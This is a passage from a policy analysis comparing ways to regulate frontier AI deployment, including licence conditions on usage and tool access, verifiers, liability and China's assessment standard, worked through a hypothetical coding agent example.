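China comes closer to requiring a licence. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, large chatbots must do both before they open to the public. Officials publish lists of registered services.

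Officials issued a technical standard in 2024 to guide the assessments, and it includes numerical tests. The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering the listed risks, many of which concern political content, discrimination and illegal material. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless questions, so that providers can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

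This pair of tests would be useful in an AI licence elsewhere, because a classifier that blocks all traffic would pass a test that measured only its catch rate. The pass marks suit only common faults, though, since a model that gives 100 bad answers in 1,000 can pass the first test.

The standard calls for providers to repeat their own assessment after important updates to the model, but it doesn't cap the number of requests. Providers must also report changes to their registered details. A company that builds a product on a registered model goes through a simpler local registration, which gives officials some knowledge of who deploys the model. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

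### What each regime reaches

In the table, a regime counts as covering an assumption if a change in that assumption can create a legal duty, even if the duty is only to write a new report.

| Regime | Usage rate | Tool access | Configuration | Internal use | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licence order of June 2026 | No | No | No | Only by foreign employees | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 |
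| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A material change requires a new report | A material change requires a new report | A material change requires a new report | Partly, mainly for models the company also sells | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026, though companies choose whether to sign the Code |
| EU commitments under Article 93 | Yes, if the provider offers a limit | Yes, if the provider offers a limit | Yes, if the provider offers a limit | Probably not for models that stay inside the company | The power has existed since August 2026 |
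| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework sets a limit | Only if the framework sets a limit | A substantial modification requires a new report | Yes, through the framework and regular summaries | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | From 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | Signed, but voluntary |
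| China's registration | No | No specific limit | Important updates call for a new self-assessment | No | Since August 2023 |

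## Are licence conditions better than the alternatives?

Suppose one customer makes nearly all of the coding agent's 100,000 runs a day. The customer then connects the agent to its cloud accounts and increases its use to a million runs. The model hasn't changed, but the safety case covers neither the new tool nor the extra use. Licence conditions could stop both changes before they do harm. Under most of the alternatives, somebody would have to discover the changes afterwards, though some alternatives are cheaper and some cover risks that licence conditions miss.

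At a million runs a day in the example, the agent is expected to get past its safeguards 3.65 times a year, or once every 100 days. Each day before somebody acts therefore adds about 0.01 expected successful attempts, not counting any new harm the tool makes possible.

### Permission in advance

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggest that developers should need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and should keep the licence only while they meet safety standards. A licence can prevent harm that a fine would only punish afterwards. They would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules can't control, and they thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

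In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) describes a scheme based on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. During training, the regulator and the developer agree on a list of requirements and a test for each. The developer runs the tests, and the regulator repeats a sample of them. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "model deployment card" that sets out the permitted conditions of deployment, and any other deployment is illegal. The customer's cloud connection would be illegal unless the card allowed it, even if nobody had foreseen such a connection. The extra runs would be illegal only if the card included a limit on use.

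One argument for such a scheme is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else and have little reason to volunteer bad news, but a developer that needs approval has to produce evidence. Another argument is that new behaviour can appear after release, so someone needs the power to order a recall. Salvador gives the example of a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937 without testing whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people, and the FDA had to send out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the bottles. Congress then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

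Drug approval is a weaker precedent for controlling use. The FDA approves a drug for stated purposes, but American doctors are generally allowed to prescribe it for other purposes. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses, most of which had little scientific support. An AI licence modelled on drug approval would bind the coding agent's developer but leave the customer free to add the tool.

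Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn of other ways that FDA-style regulation fits AI poorly. They say that the regulated product is hard to define, and that nobody understands the possible harms well enough to put probabilities on them. Harm may also spread from one system to others, and several organisations share the work of building and running a model. Conditions on use help with the first problem, because an inspector can count runs without deciding what the "product" is, but they don't help with harms nobody has thought of.

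### Regulating the developer as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that models and their uses change too fast to be good targets for regulation. They would instead regulate companies that spend heavily on AI research, perhaps more than $1 billion a year.

Rules based on training compute can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Rules about uses can instead cover too much. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a Texas bill might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising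 a job on social media. They also point out that some risks come from a company's security, its staff or the way it combines models, and a rule about one model would miss these.

Much of this argument concerns which companies a law should cover, and a law that covers large developers can still impose licence conditions on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear-style operating licences as the strict end of what such a law could contain, without endorsing them. At the lighter end, a developer would report regularly on new capabilities, and would also report any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, such as building a model into a new system.

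In the example, however, the customer makes the decision, so the developer might have nothing to report until the next regular date. With quarterly reports, the delay could be three months, enough time for about 0.9 successful attempts. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* favours continuous supervision, which could shorten the delay because an official could ask for usage figures at any time. GovAI acknowledges that supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily. A written limit reduces that danger because the developer knows in advance what it may do.

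### Independent verifiers

Fathom (2026), a non-profit, wants the government to license private bodies that compete to verify developers' safety work. It supports the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would create such a market. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it doesn't fix detailed technical standards in law. This is an advantage because a verifier could adopt a better test of the classifier within weeks.

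A verifier could also learn of the customer's changes quickly, because it would have access to the developer's records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But it could not stop the extra runs. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and one break-in every 100 days would probably not qualify. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

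Fathom expects the government to revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. If harms are rare, that could take years. Verifiers would also have a reason to be lenient, like the certifiers in California's SB 813. The government would do better to test verifiers directly, for example by giving them all a safety case with a deliberate error.

In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the trade group NetChoice objects that audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. Checking a usage cap requires little more than run counts, but a verifier or licensing agency has to see much more to judge the safety case itself.

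### Courts, lawsuits and publication

Anthropic has proposed reserving the power to stop a model for emergencies. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The government would have to persuade someone independent, which it did not have to do before it restricted Anthropic's models in June. A judge can act within days if necessary, but the coding agent's customer could probably continue for years without creating a risk that large.

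Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes fines based on worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. These would deter a large company better than a fixed sum. Fines still have to enforce some rule, and a licence condition could be that rule.

With liability, a regulator doesn't have to choose a limit on use, because a developer that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to work out how much use is safe. In the example, though, a problem might go unnoticed until the first break-in, and the victim might never trace the break-in to the agent. Liability is also weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose extra use creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but a company worth $10 billion has an expected loss of only $1 million.

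An insurer could respond sooner if its policy required the policyholder to report new tools and set a premium for each run. These terms would in effect be deployment conditions in a private contract, but insurers have few past claims to base prices on. A government can also require both a licence and insurance, as the United States does for nuclear operators.

People also disagree about whether developers should be liable for what users do. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a forum post, summarises Ball's comparison with older technologies. Someone cheated over the telephone can't sue the telephone company, but a power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire. A developer that lets use rise far beyond what it assessed looks more like the power company. Ball proposes a safe harbour that would protect qualifying developers from lawsuits over misuse. A legislature could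 make that protection depend on the developer staying within the safety case's assumptions.

Publication duties are the least burdensome option and already exist in California. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic supported them in 2025, before they passed, because it thought Washington was too slow. Published risk assessments and incident reports would also help a future regulator set sensible limits. But a customer's new tool and extra runs may not trigger a new report, and publication alone gives nobody the power to stop them.

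| Approach | Who would know of the changes | Who could act | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | The developer, from its run count and the agent's tool requests | The developer can refuse the runs, and the regulator can penalise it if it doesn't | Immediately, if the developer obeys |
| Developer-wide reporting | The developer, then the regulator | Depends on the regulator's other powers | Perhaps three months |
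| Independent verifiers | The verifier, if it checks the logs | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Days to discover, but perhaps never to stop |
| Court orders | The developer or an evaluator | A judge, in an emergency | Perhaps never |
| Liability | The victim, if it can trace the harm | A court | Probably years |
| Publication alone | Perhaps only the developer and customer | Nobody | No deadline |

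The first row assumes that the licence covers tools as well as runs, and that the customer doesn't disguise the new tool as an approved one.

### Staff to set the conditions

A regulator needs experts to judge whether 100,000 runs a day is a reasonable limit. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without experts will depend on the companies it regulates, enforce the rules weakly and perhaps come to serve the industry. GovAI notes that developers have much more technical expertise than regulators and pay much better.

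Even a respected regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can have this problem. Salvador cites its record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. But two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Certification should catch undisclosed changes, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't know that Boeing had made an automatic flight-control system more powerful during development.

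More funding can help a regulator, within limits. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and in return the FDA has accepted target dates for its decisions. Approvals have become faster, but Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. An AI regulator could charge similar fees, but it should not have to approve an application just because time has run out.

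The regulator's workload depends heavily on who needs approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If ten developers each submit one update a month, and each update takes three specialists a month to review, the regulator needs 30 specialists. If 1,000 deployers also each request one new tool a year, and each request takes as much work as a model update, the regulator needs another 250. Approving each type of tool once for all deployers would therefore save far more work than reviewing fewer models.

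### Numbers that go out of date

The history of o1-mini shows how quickly a numerical threshold can become outdated. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it also counts the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning and lets an official raise the threshold.

A threshold that decides which models a law covers can miss a dangerous one. An old usage cap is usually too strict and prevents runs that new evidence would show to be safe, but a new jailbreak can make it too generous. The cap should therefore expire after a fixed time, perhaps a year, unless the developer shows that the safety case still supports it.

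A usage limit can also be easier to change when it is set in a licence rather than in statute. A 2017 attempt to raise the statutory cap on exempted vehicles failed in Congress, whereas the FAA raised SpaceX's launch limit about nine months after its first draft assessment. A legislature should therefore let the regulator set usage limits in each licence and publish its reasons.

### The cost to smaller firms

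Much of the cost of a safety case does not depend on the company's size. If a safety case costs $20 million a year to prepare and maintain, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion and 40 percent for one earning $50 million. Such costs can be very high in nuclear licensing, where NuScale, a small American reactor company, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design approval.

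Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. The FDA similarly waives its fee, now more than $4 million, for a small company's first drug application, though the company still has to pay for its clinical trials. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would exempt small developers. That is reasonable if only the largest companies can build the most dangerous models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to others.

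Deployers need separate treatment because many are small. A regulator could reasonably require a firm with ten employees to use only approved tools, but not to write a safety case for each one.

### Use that moves elsewhere

Strict conditions may drive customers to downloaded or foreign models, and even a small shift could matter. Suppose 1 percent of the coding agent's original 100,000 daily runs move to a downloaded model that attempts break-ins as often but has no classifier. Those runs would produce about 0.37 successful break-ins a year, as many as the other 99 percent.

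Substitutes can also appear quickly. Anderljung and colleagues report that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model were on public websites within a week of its limited release in 2023, and that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Salvador reports that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion weights could outperform the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, on a standard test. These cases are old and may not be typical, but they suggest that the protection from licensing one developer's model may last months or a few years.

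A state can keep driverless cars without a permit off its own roads, but the company can move them to a state that doesn't require one. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which required no permit, and in March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian there.

A country can protect itself in the same limited way by regulating deployers at home. For example, it could require banks to get approval before giving any model access to payment accounts, whoever built the model. Most banks would comply but criminals would not, so conditions are likely to work better against accidents in law-abiding organisations than against deliberate misuse.

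### Combining the options

Most of these approaches can work together. A spending threshold can determine which developers need a licence, and the licence can set limits based on the few assumptions that matter most, such as those about usage rate and tool access. Private verifiers can check the logs and run the classifier tests, so the regulator would have to hire fewer experts. The developer can publish its limits so that customers and journalists also know what to look for. Insurance can pay for accidents within the limits, and an emergency power can deal with dangers that weren't anticipated in the conditions.

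Some combinations would conflict. Under Anthropic's draft, no federal agency could suspend a model by itself. A licensing agency could set a usage cap, but it could suspend a developer that ignored the cap only with a judge's approval and only if a catastrophe were imminent. The FRONTIER Act would constrain a licensing agency less, because its exclusive procedure covers only federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. The Act would also stop states from adding their own disclosure and audit duties for developers on such risks, but it preserves state rules on use and deployment, so a state could probably still decide which tools a hospital may connect to a model.
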